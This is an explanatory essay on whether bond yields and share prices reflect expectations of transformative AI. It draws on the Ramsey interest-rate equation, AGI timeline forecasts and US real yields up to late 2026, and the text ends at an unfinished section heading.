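# Do Financial Markets Price AI Risk? Market Efficiency, Short Investor Horizons and the Evidence

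## What would it mean for a price to include a distant AI risk?

Investors in financial markets buy and sell claims on future payments, mainly company shares and the bonds that governments and companies issue to borrow money. Many of those payments are decades away. By then, artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up economic growth, ruin established companies or cause a catastrophe, and economists disagree about whether share and bond prices reflect these possibilities. The answer is also of interest outside finance, because a price that took proper account of AI would be a forecast by investors who stand to lose a great deal of money if they are wrong.

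Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, although forecasters' definitions differ, sometimes widely. Transformative AI is AI with a large, lasting effect on living standards or on human survival. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses a similar definition. AGI might exist for some years without being transformative if companies were slow to adopt it or governments restricted its use.

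### How a price takes in the future

A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can be lent at interest and next year's may never be paid. Investors allow for both by discounting, which means dividing each expected payment by a factor that grows with the wait. At a discount rate of 8% a year, $1 is worth 93 cents today if it is due in one year, 46 cents if due in ten and 10 cents if due in thirty. The price of a share is the sum of the discounted payments investors expect from it.

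Consider a company that will pay its shareholders $1 a share a year from now and 3% more each year after that, for ever. At 8%, the share is worth

1/1.08 + 1.03/1.08² + 1.03²/1.08³ + … = 1/(0.08 − 0.03) = 20 dollars.

Payments after year 10 account for $12.45 of that total, or (1.03/1.08)¹⁰ = 62%. Payments after year 20 account for 39%, and payments over the next three years for only 13%.

Now suppose investors learn that there is a one-in-five chance that AI will destroy the company's business just after its tenth payment. The expected loss is a fifth of $12.45, or about $2.50, so the share price should fall at once to about $17.50, and further if investors also want compensation for bearing the uncertainty. The price would then include the distant AI risk, having dropped 12% while the company's earnings were still unchanged.

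Inferring the risk from the price is much harder. A buyer who saw no AI risk would also pay $17.50 if the discount rate were 8.7% instead of 8%, or if the payments grew 2.3% a year instead of 3%, and nobody observes either rate directly.

A single discount rate also hides something that matters a great deal for AI, namely that the value of a dollar depends on the circumstances in which it arrives. Economists handle this with the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. Andrews and Farboodi write the price V of a future payment Y as

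V = E[M × Y],

where M is the stochastic discount factor and E stands for the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. M is high in futures where people are poor and would be glad of an extra dollar, and low in futures where people are rich.

Better prospects for a company can lower its price if they come with a rise in everyone's wealth. This mechanism is standard, though the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a company will pay $100 in twenty years, in an ordinary future where M is 0.5, so the claim is worth $50 today. Then investors begin to see an even chance of an AI boom, in which the company would pay $300 but everyone would be so rich that M would be only 0.1. The expected payment doubles to $200, but the value of the claim falls to $40 (0.5 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 300).

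Theorists usually assume that M is never zero, because otherwise an investor could get a claim for free that sometimes pays out. Andrews and Farboodi relax this assumption for AI. After human extinction, nobody is left to value a payout, so M is zero. M could also be zero in a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can already consume without limit, so an extra dollar has no value.

Bonds are simpler than shares because the borrower promises a fixed amount. If investors are sure that the US government will pay, a change in the price of its bonds reflects a change in M, whereas a share price may move with expected payments, M or both. Investors usually quote a bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it pays. A bond that costs 50 cents and pays $1 in thirty years yields 2.3% a year, and its yield rises if its price falls.

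In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should raise real yields, the annual returns on bonds after inflation. They prefer to test this on inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, the most direct measure of real yields comes from TIPS, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Calculating a real yield from an ordinary bond requires subtracting an estimate of the inflation that investors expect, and such estimates are poor. The three economists concede that inflation-linked yields also vary with risk and with how easily the bonds trade.

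### Efficient markets, and why they are hard to test

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what the investment's risk would justify. The reasoning is that competition moves prices, because a trader who thinks a share is too cheap keeps buying it until it no longer looks cheap. Chow and colleagues stress that this does not make the price correct. They call the current price "almost certainly wrong", and say only that nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower.

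Institutional investors, which invest other people's money, do much of the trading that is supposed to keep prices accurate. They include pension funds, mutual funds, insurers, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds. They have analysts and capital, but their clients may judge them on the results of a few years. This is one way short-termism (giving near-term results more weight than their value justifies) could affect prices. Even a patient trader faces limits to arbitrage, the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. For example, someone who bets on an event in 2040 may run out of money long before then.

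Chow and colleagues cite two old cases as evidence that markets process information well. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share prices seem to have reflected which firm was responsible before any definitive information was public. After hydrogen bomb tests were announced in 1954, the shares of lithium producers rose 461%, while those of firms producing other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian, then at the research organisation RAND, inferred from this that the bomb contained lithium, and RAND's leadership suppressed his paper.

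In both stories, the relevant fact already existed and somebody knew it. Nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive, so no insider can leak the date, and a trader who guesses it correctly may wait many years for confirmation. Chow and colleagues themselves list tests of how well markets forecast over long periods among the research still to be done.

Every test of market efficiency also faces what economists call the joint hypothesis problem, which Chow and colleagues trace to Eugene Fama's work of 1970. To show that a price is wrong, an economist needs a model of what the price should be. If the actual price differs from the model's, investors may have overlooked something or the model may be mistaken, and the difference alone is not enough to tell which. For example, an economist who is confident of the 8% discount rate and has never heard of the AI risk will call the $17.50 share a bargain,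 while one who uses 8.7% will call it fairly priced.

### Four outcomes that investors might price

"AI risk" is a loose phrase, and it covers outcomes that would affect prices in quite different ways.

One possibility is that AI companies earn very large profits. This would raise the payments that owners of chipmakers, model developers and cloud companies can expect, without necessarily changing much else.

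Displacement risk is the risk that new technology moves profits from existing firms and workers to new ones. Researchers can look for it in the share prices of threatened firms, such as a software seller whose customers could soon have an AI system write the same programs for them.

AI might also make the whole economy grow faster. Chow and colleagues define "explosive growth" as growth of at least 30% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Growth that fast would change the value of future money for everybody, and so the prices of assets with no connection to AI, including Treasury bonds. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who heads research on transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic, thinks full automation of AI research could bring a growth explosion within as little as three years (Cole 2026, *One Economist's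 Case for Taking AI Seriously*). In the same interview, he says that AI is not yet visible anywhere in the macroeconomic statistics.

Finally, AI could cause a catastrophe, and the effect on prices depends largely on whether anyone survives. If people survive but are poor, M is high, and a bond that still pays becomes more valuable. After extinction, M is zero and no asset is worth anything. Andrews and Farboodi use the pricing formula to show that a higher chance of M being zero in a given year reduces the value of all payments due that year by the same proportion, so their relative prices don't change. The relative price of an AI company's and an oil company's 2050 dividends therefore carries no information about the chance of extinction. Any such information has to come from the level of prices.

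Pointing to the stock market skips these distinctions. Late in 2025 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its US panel of prominent economists whether AI would substantially raise economic growth. Pete Klenow of Stanford replied, "The stock market seems to think so." The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had by then gained around 15% for the year, and the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* attributes much of the rise to optimism about AI.

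A share price depends on the profits that the company's owners will collect, and those can rise sharply even if the economy grows no faster. If businesses stop paying $100 billion a year to older software firms and pay it to an AI company instead, the AI company's shares go up, but national income need not change. The AI company's share price alone would not show whether the revenue came from those firms or from entirely new customers. Andrews and Farboodi begin by distinguishing belief in AI's transformative potential from belief in profit opportunities that may never lead to general prosperity.

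Faster growth for everyone is hard to detect in AI share prices because, as the invented company illustrates, it can raise future payments while lowering the value of each future dollar. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish devote an appendix to the subject, using the example of Google's parent company Alphabet, whose share price they describe as the discounted value of future cash flows. In their main text, they say that AI which does what people want could lower share prices by pushing up discount rates. Extinction would leave no shareholder to profit from it, so a high share price for a chipmaker cannot be a sign that investors fear it.

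A boom in AI shares is thus evidence about the profits investors expect AI companies to make, but it does not settle the other outcomes. Inferring economic growth from those expected profits takes further assumptions. Wachter and Wachter (2026), as summarised by Andrews and Farboodi, supply some through a structural model that uses large technology firms' capital spending and industry forecasts. They conclude that the spending implies high expected GDP growth, with wide uncertainty. Their inference starts from the firms' spending and depends on the model being sound.

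### What forecasters expect

Prices can only have missed something if well-informed people expect it. There are many forecasts, but they concern different events, and the word "AGI" is very vague on its own. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, spoke of already being there. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

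The detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the authors think this will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

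The group had revised its view sharply. Before the update, even its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of that pace below 4%. They published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

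Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In the same interview, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

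Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with even odds of full automation by 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether better AI systems could use a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that research speeds itself up and a decade of progress fits into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than half. They agreed that the difference is not huge and that society should be preparing in either case.

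Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). This is a forecast of what AI could do, and the chance that AI actually overthrows the government is smaller.

Economists, asked about growth, sound like people discussing another technology. The Clark Center asked whether, within ten years, adoption of AI would bring a "substantial increase" in how fast real income per person grows in the US and Western Europe. The Clark Center weighted the answers by each economist's confidence:

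| Panel | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

Few said no. Daron Acemoglu of MIT did, arguing that applications able to raise productivity substantially do not exist yet and that complex organisations will take time to adopt them. Those who agreed did not necessarily expect anything dramatic, because the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines "substantial" as large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute agreed, and thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth, a threshold far below 30%.

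*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a larger group of economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but forecast annual US growth of only 2.5%, compared with official and private baselines of 1.7–2.0%. Even when asked to assume a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast growth of just 3.5%. Over 25 years, that extra percentage point would make the economy about 27% larger than it would be with 2.5% growth, a large gain but far short of explosive growth.

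The economists' reasons were mostly about bottlenecks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some cite limits on energy, chips and the speed of building data centres, and several point out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. An investor could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's dates but share the economists' view of growth, and so see little reason to sell a thirty-year bond.

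### Wrong forecasts, wrong prices or a wrong reading

At the end of 2022, the real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was 1.6%, and Chow and colleagues judged that investors considered transformative AI within ten years very unlikely. Forecasters have since made much bolder predictions about its arrival. If prices and forecasts do conflict, the error could have several sources, and more than one may contribute.

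The forecasters may be wrong. The boldest of them are extrapolating a recent acceleration at one company, and a group that moves its dates so far in three months may have to move them again. But recent forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. However, Todd scored predictions about what AI systems can do, and forecasts of explosive growth have no such record yet.

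The prices may instead be wrong, either because the investors who set them do not look far enough ahead or because those who do cannot wait long enough for their trades to pay off. The usual objection is that if bond yields were far wrong, investors could make large profits by trading against the error, and someone should already have done so.

Or people may be misreading the prices. Inferring low expectations from low yields requires a model in which transformative AI raises interest rates, and Caleb Maresca of New York University has built one in which it lowers them. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. If his model is closer to the truth than the standard one, investors could be expecting AGI quite soon without any rise in bond yields.

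## What should interest rates do if investors expect AGI?

Investors have no large, liquid market for betting on when AGI will arrive. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says this gap led him to study interest rates. In a podcast interview, Benzell and Fradkin's *Basil Halperin*, he complained that people lose no money when their forecasts on sites such as Metaculus are wrong. The best real-money question he knew of was about a harder version of the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

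Halperin and coauthors Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish looked instead for an existing price that transformative AI would move in a predictable direction, and they chose the long-term real interest rate. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone far richer soon, or if they expect it to kill everyone before they can spend the savings. In either case they save less and try to borrow more, so the interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. A low long-term real rate would then be evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon.

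### The interest rate equation

The equation comes from asking when a household is just willing to lend. Suppose it consumes one dollar less this year and lends the dollar at a real interest rate r. It loses the value of a dollar's consumption now and gains the value of 1 + r dollars next year, if it is still alive. If the gain were larger than the loss, households would lend more and push r down. If it were smaller, they would lend less and r would rise. At the market rate the two are equal:

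u′(now) = (1 + r) × β × (1 − m) × E[u′(next year)].

Here u′ is the value of one more dollar of consumption, β is slightly below 1 and represents impatience, m is the chance that humanity dies out during the year, and E is the average over the futures in which people survive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with a separate term for each influence on the interest rate.

Impatience contributes ρ, often about 1% a year. With no growth and no danger, people would still want that much for waiting.

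The annual chance of extinction, m, adds to the interest rate. A lender who faces a 2% chance each year of dying before being repaid needs roughly two extra percentage points of interest.

Growth adds γ × g to the interest rate, where g is the average growth rate of consumption (measured in logarithms) and γ is risk aversion. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ%. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much. A lender who expects to be richer next year therefore wants more interest for giving up a dollar today.

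Uncertainty works in the other direction. A bad year hurts more than an equally good year helps, so people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution and accept a lower rate. If s is the standard deviation of growth, the deduction is ½γ²s². Altogether,

r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²s².

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this equation, with impatience and extinction combined in a single term. The equation assumes that growth is lognormally distributed. Economists call the version without the deduction the Ramsey rule.

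In their example, ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no uncertainty. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and explosive growth of 30% gives 31%. In their data, real rates never exceeded 5%.

Faster growth can raise long-term yields today even if it is years away, because the yield on a long bond depends on average growth over the bond's whole life. If investors were certain that growth would be 2% a year for twenty years and then 30% a year for ten, they would expect it to average 11.3% a year, and the 30-year real yield would be about 12.3% today.

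The equation deals with the supply of savings, but AI may also increase the demand for them. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that technology companies' borrowing for data centres is probably pushing rates up already, and mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has made both arguments. In a speech quoted in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026), he expected companies to invest more, and households to save less because they anticipate higher lifetime earnings.

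### How large the effect would be

A short calculation turns a probability of AGI into a bond yield. Take a bond that pays $1 in T years, and suppose that money will be nearly worthless once AGI has arrived, whether because everyone is rich or because everyone is dead. The bond is then worth having only if AGI has not arrived by the time it pays. If the chance of AGI before that date is p, the bond's price falls to 1 − p times what it would otherwise have been. With continuous compounding, a bond with yield y costs e^(−yT), so the fall in price raises the yield by

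−ln(1 − p) / T.

For example, a 30-year bond yielding 2% costs 55 cents. A 50% chance of AGI halves the price to 27 cents and raises the yield to 4.3%. The table gives the increase in yield for other cases, in percentage points.

| Chance of AGI before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 2.88 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 3.47 | 2.31 |
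| 80% | 16.09 | 8.05 | 5.36 |

This simplifies the model of Chow and his co-authors, in which a dollar keeps some value after aligned AI arrives, but keeps less the faster the economy grows. Suppose AGI comes ten years before a 30-year bond matures, and growth then runs at 30% a year instead of 2%. By maturity, people are 11 times as rich as they would have been, and with γ at 1 a dollar has 9% of its usual value. A 50% chance of this adds 2.0 percentage points to the 30-year yield, close to the 2.3 in the table. But if AGI only raises growth to 5%, people end up 34% richer, a dollar keeps three quarters of its value, and the same 50% chance adds less than half a point.

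Investors could thus be confident that AGI is coming and expect a healthy boom from it, yet bond yields would hardly change. Halperin accepts this, telling the Mercatus Center that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates, and that the method is a "gut check" for growth of 10% or 30%.

Small probabilities of AGI are also hard to detect. The US 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of the year. According to the formula, a rise of 1.6 points would mean the chance of AGI within thirty years had gone from zero to 38% in nine months. Halperin thinks the increase in rates since the pandemic probably has more to do with monetary policy and the fight against inflation. A 10% chance of AGI would add only about a third of a point to yields, which can't be distinguished from other changes when yields move this much.

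### Has growth raised real rates in the past?

The argument depends on real rates rising when people expect faster growth, but economists had found surprisingly little evidence that they do. Andrews and Farboodi list five earlier studies, published between 2013 and 2024, in which the relationship was modest or even negative.

Chow and colleagues think that much of this earlier work measured the wrong thing. To get real yields from ordinary bonds, researchers usually estimated expected inflation by extending past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at about 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been about one percentage point too low. The time span also matters. When a central bank raises interest rates, it slows the economy for a year or two, so high rates go with low growth in the short run even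 if fast growth causes high rates in the long run.

They therefore used ten-year yields and removed inflation in two other ways. One was to take yields directly from inflation-linked bonds, which only some countries issue. The other was to take ordinary bond yields and subtract the inflation that professional forecasters expected over ten years, using surveys covering 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk, then compared the resulting real rates with the growth that the same forecasters expected.

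Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.60 to 0.65 points higher when measured with inflation-linked bonds, but only 0.19 points higher with ordinary bonds. The economists put more trust in regressions that use changes over time, because these remove any constant error in measuring a country's real rate. In those regressions, a one-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise in the real rate of 0.2 to 1 point, and 0.53 points on average. All the estimates were positive, and nearly all were significant at the 5% level.

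If nothing else is interfering, that coefficient estimates γ. At 0.53, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by 15 percentage points instead of 28, which would still be an enormous effect. But to avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, so applying the estimate to explosive growth assumes that the relationship holds far outside the range they observed.

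Expected growth also explained at most 10% of the variation in real rates in the regressions on changes. The correlation doesn't establish causation either. An ageing population, for example, may both slow growth and increase saving, making growth and interest rates fall together even if neither affects the other. The November 2023 version was meant to address this with news about patents, which changes growth expectations for reasons unrelated to bonds, but that part was unfinished. By December 2024 the paper had a new title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract stated that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the result of the June 2026 version more modestly, as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth.

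### Long timelines or a mistaken market

In their original post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates were low everywhere they looked. The US 30-year real yield had averaged 0.7% over 2022, and the ten-year real yield had been below −1% that March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%, so its buyers had agreed to lose purchasing power every year for half a century. Austria's 100-year bond, which is not protected against inflation, yielded less than 3%.

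Either markets were right and transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on higher rates, though such a bet has its own problems. The three economists estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the US Treasury market alone. They leaned towards trusting the market, and described their argument as one of several models that people should consult.

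The calculation above supports only part of the post's conclusion. A 50% chance of AGI within ten years would add 6.9 points to the ten-year yield. That yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without the prospect of AGI it would have had to be −5.3%, which is very hard to believe. If the model is right, the post's claim that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years therefore looks sound.

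The evidence about longer timelines is weaker. A well-known 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. That implies roughly even odds within the life of a 30-year bond, which should add about 2.3 points to its yield. Subtracting those points from the actual yield of 1.6% leaves −0.7%, which is low, but the actual yield had itself been negative only nine months earlier. Chow and colleagues used Cotra's probabilities in a fuller model and concluded that real rates should have been substantially higher. The strength of that conclusion depends on how confident one is about what the rate would be without AI.

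Halperin has narrowed his claims. In March 2026, with the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, he told the Mercatus Center that markets are not pricing in a transformation in the next five or ten years, and "maybe" not in the next twenty. He thinks a rapid acceleration after that is quite possible.

### Would people spend more if they feared extinction?

One doubt about the argument is that people who expect the world to end may still not borrow heavily, because they would have to repay the debt if they survived. It may be wiser for them to plan for survival, since the plan matters only if they survive.

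The equation already allows for this. The household still plans for next year, but gives it slightly less weight because it might not survive that long. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, a dollar saved is worth 1% less to the household, and an interest rate one percentage point higher makes up for the difference. Rates would rise if many savers put just a little less into bonds.

Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on interest rates and extinction, so their best evidence on whether people behave like this concerns the risk of individual death. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy that lengthened people's lives led them to save more and spend more on education. When researchers there corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, those people invested more in crops and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carry the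 gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies support the mechanism, but one person saving less does not raise a national interest rate. The response to extinction risk could be stronger than these studies suggest, because a dying parent may keep saving for the children, whereas extinction leaves no heirs. It could also be weaker, because predictions of AI catastrophe are disputed and easy to ignore, unlike the definite result of a genetic test.

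Research on the Cold War should be more relevant because nuclear war threatened everyone at once. The economists wrote in their January 2023 post that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In the November paper, Chow and colleagues report mostly the opposite. A higher perceived risk went with a higher savings rate in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and in US data over time, but with a lower one in a comparison of 19 countries. This evidence is too inconsistent to give much support to either conclusion.

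Ordinary households may never think about AGI, but that alone would not keep interest rates low, because professional investors could still anticipate it and sell bonds. Chow and colleagues cite a model in which consumers are short-sighted but investors in financial markets are not.

### Uncertainty and disasters that people survive

The deduction for uncertainty is a more serious problem, because AI makes the future harder to predict. In 2025 work that Christensen and Rudebusch discuss, the economist Łukasz Rachel suggests that uncertainty from such a large technological revolution could increase precautionary saving and lower interest rates.

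The deduction for uncertainty can be large for long bonds. Suppose investors raise their forecast of average growth over the next thirty years from 2% to 5%, but their forecast now has a standard deviation (s) of three percentage points. If γ is 2, the faster growth adds 6 points to the 30-year yield. The uncertainty subtracts 5.4 points, because the deduction is ½γ²s²T when one unknown growth rate applies for T years. The yield therefore rises by only 0.6 points, even though investors expect growth to more than double.

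Chow and colleagues agree that uncertainty can reverse the effect, but they show that if AI makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none, rates rise however uncertain the gains are. In the example, most of the deduction comes from the one-in-six chance that growth turns out below the old forecast of 2%. An investor who thinks AI will bring either explosive growth or business as usual has no reason to save more, but one who also fears mass unemployment or a war might save more.

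Disasters that leave survivors have the same effect. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before a bond matures, and another 10% chance that it will halve everyone's consumption while the government still pays its debts. With γ at 1, a dollar is worth nothing in the first case and twice as much as usual in the second. The average value of a dollar is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, the same as it would be without AI, so the bond's yield does not change even though these investors would be very worried about AI.

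Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model in which interest rates rise moderately even though uncertainty about whether an AI boom will come leads people to save heavily as a precaution.

### Growth in new goods

Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that an economy can grow in two ways. It can make more of what it already makes, or it can make things that were previously unavailable or much worse. People tire of more of the same, so an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. But if AI makes available new things that people badly want, a dollar may buy more satisfaction in the future than it does today, and people would save more. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy medical treatment by 2045 that adds twenty healthy years to their life has a strong reason to save.

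Chow and colleagues accept this logic and cite the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high even if consumption grows without limit. In that case the prospect of abundance would not raise interest rates, although the prospect of extinction still would. They make a similar concession for people who care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. If everyone gets richer together, such people feel no better off and have no reason to save less.

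The historical evidence weakens this objection. Past growth also brought new goods, such as antibiotics, air travel and mobile phones, yet real rates in the cross-country data still rose with expected growth. New goods may be one reason the estimated coefficient is closer to 0.5 than to 1. The objection would be decisive only if new goods made up a much larger share of AI-driven growth than of past growth, which is possible but hard to establish in advance.

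### Gains that go to a few people

The equation treats the population as one household. If AI makes only a small group in Silicon Valley very rich, most people will have as much reason to save as ever. Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023. They argued that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich, who would want to spend early, would dominate. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

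Caleb Maresca's model, in which AGI lowers interest rates, challenges the first reply. Its households differ in what they own. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the mechanism, AI moves wealth towards people who hold risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may instead own few shares and live on wages that AI threatens. They expect to be poorer, so they buy bonds for protection. According to the abstract published by Marginal Revolution, the extra return that shares offer over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%, and bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

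Which side is right depends on which investors set bond yields at the margin. Wealthy shareholders who expect a boom could sell their bonds, or borrow against their shares, and spend the money now. If they do this on a large scale, yields rise as Chow and colleagues predict. If they own few bonds and cannot or will not borrow much, worried wage earners set the yield. Chow and colleagues' second reply is an assumption about politics and technology as much as economics, because machines that do nearly all the work could in principle produce explosive growth that benefits whoever owns them.

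Inequality can also push rates up. An earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), assumes that households will control AI labour in proportion to their wealth. Households that expect this have a new reason to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, which Blockworks describes as a race to invest. Capital then earns rent and also secures a share of the future AI workforce. Households accept a lower rent in return for that share, but borrowers must pay them enough interest to make up for the share they give up by lending. One-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race, well before AI has automated anything.

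The 2025 model is easier to check than the later one, in which rates fall, because a one-year rate above 10% would be obvious. Rates in 2026 are far below that level, so investors either do not expect such a race or do not expect it soon. The later model predicts low yields, which would also occur if investors expected nothing unusual from AI.

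## Is AI the reason long-term real interest rates have risen?

Real yields have risen since January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that they were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI. By August 2026 the US 30-year real yield was about 3%, twice its earlier level. Growing belief in AGI would raise real yields, but so would heavy borrowing or tighter monetary policy.

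| | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | −1.06% | −0.44% |
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.62% | 1.93% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.97% |

Most of these figures are monthly averages from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, in *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The last 30-year figure comes from an auction on 20 August. TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that it was the highest at any such auction since October 2001. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, described the 30-year real yield that month as close to an 18-year high.

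The ten-year real yield kept rising in the autumn and averaged 2.78% in October, according to FRED. It fell to 2.60% by the end of that month, then jumped from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). In early December it stood at 2.95% (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). That was higher than the monthly average of 2.89% in November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis.

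The timing suggests that AI doesn't explain all of the rise. The 30-year real yield rose by two percentage points in the year to November 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the last day of that month. The yield has risen by about 1.4 points since.

A yield of 3% also doesn't need an unusual explanation. The 30-year real yield was already 2.16% in February 2010, and it peaked at 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, though Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) warns that thin trading exaggerated yield movements in those years.

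Higher expected inflation can't be the main direct cause of the 2026 rise. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) compared ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds with TIPS from late February to late September and found that most of the increase was in the real yield. Inflation may still matter indirectly if investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates to fight it.

### Faster growth, or more borrowing?

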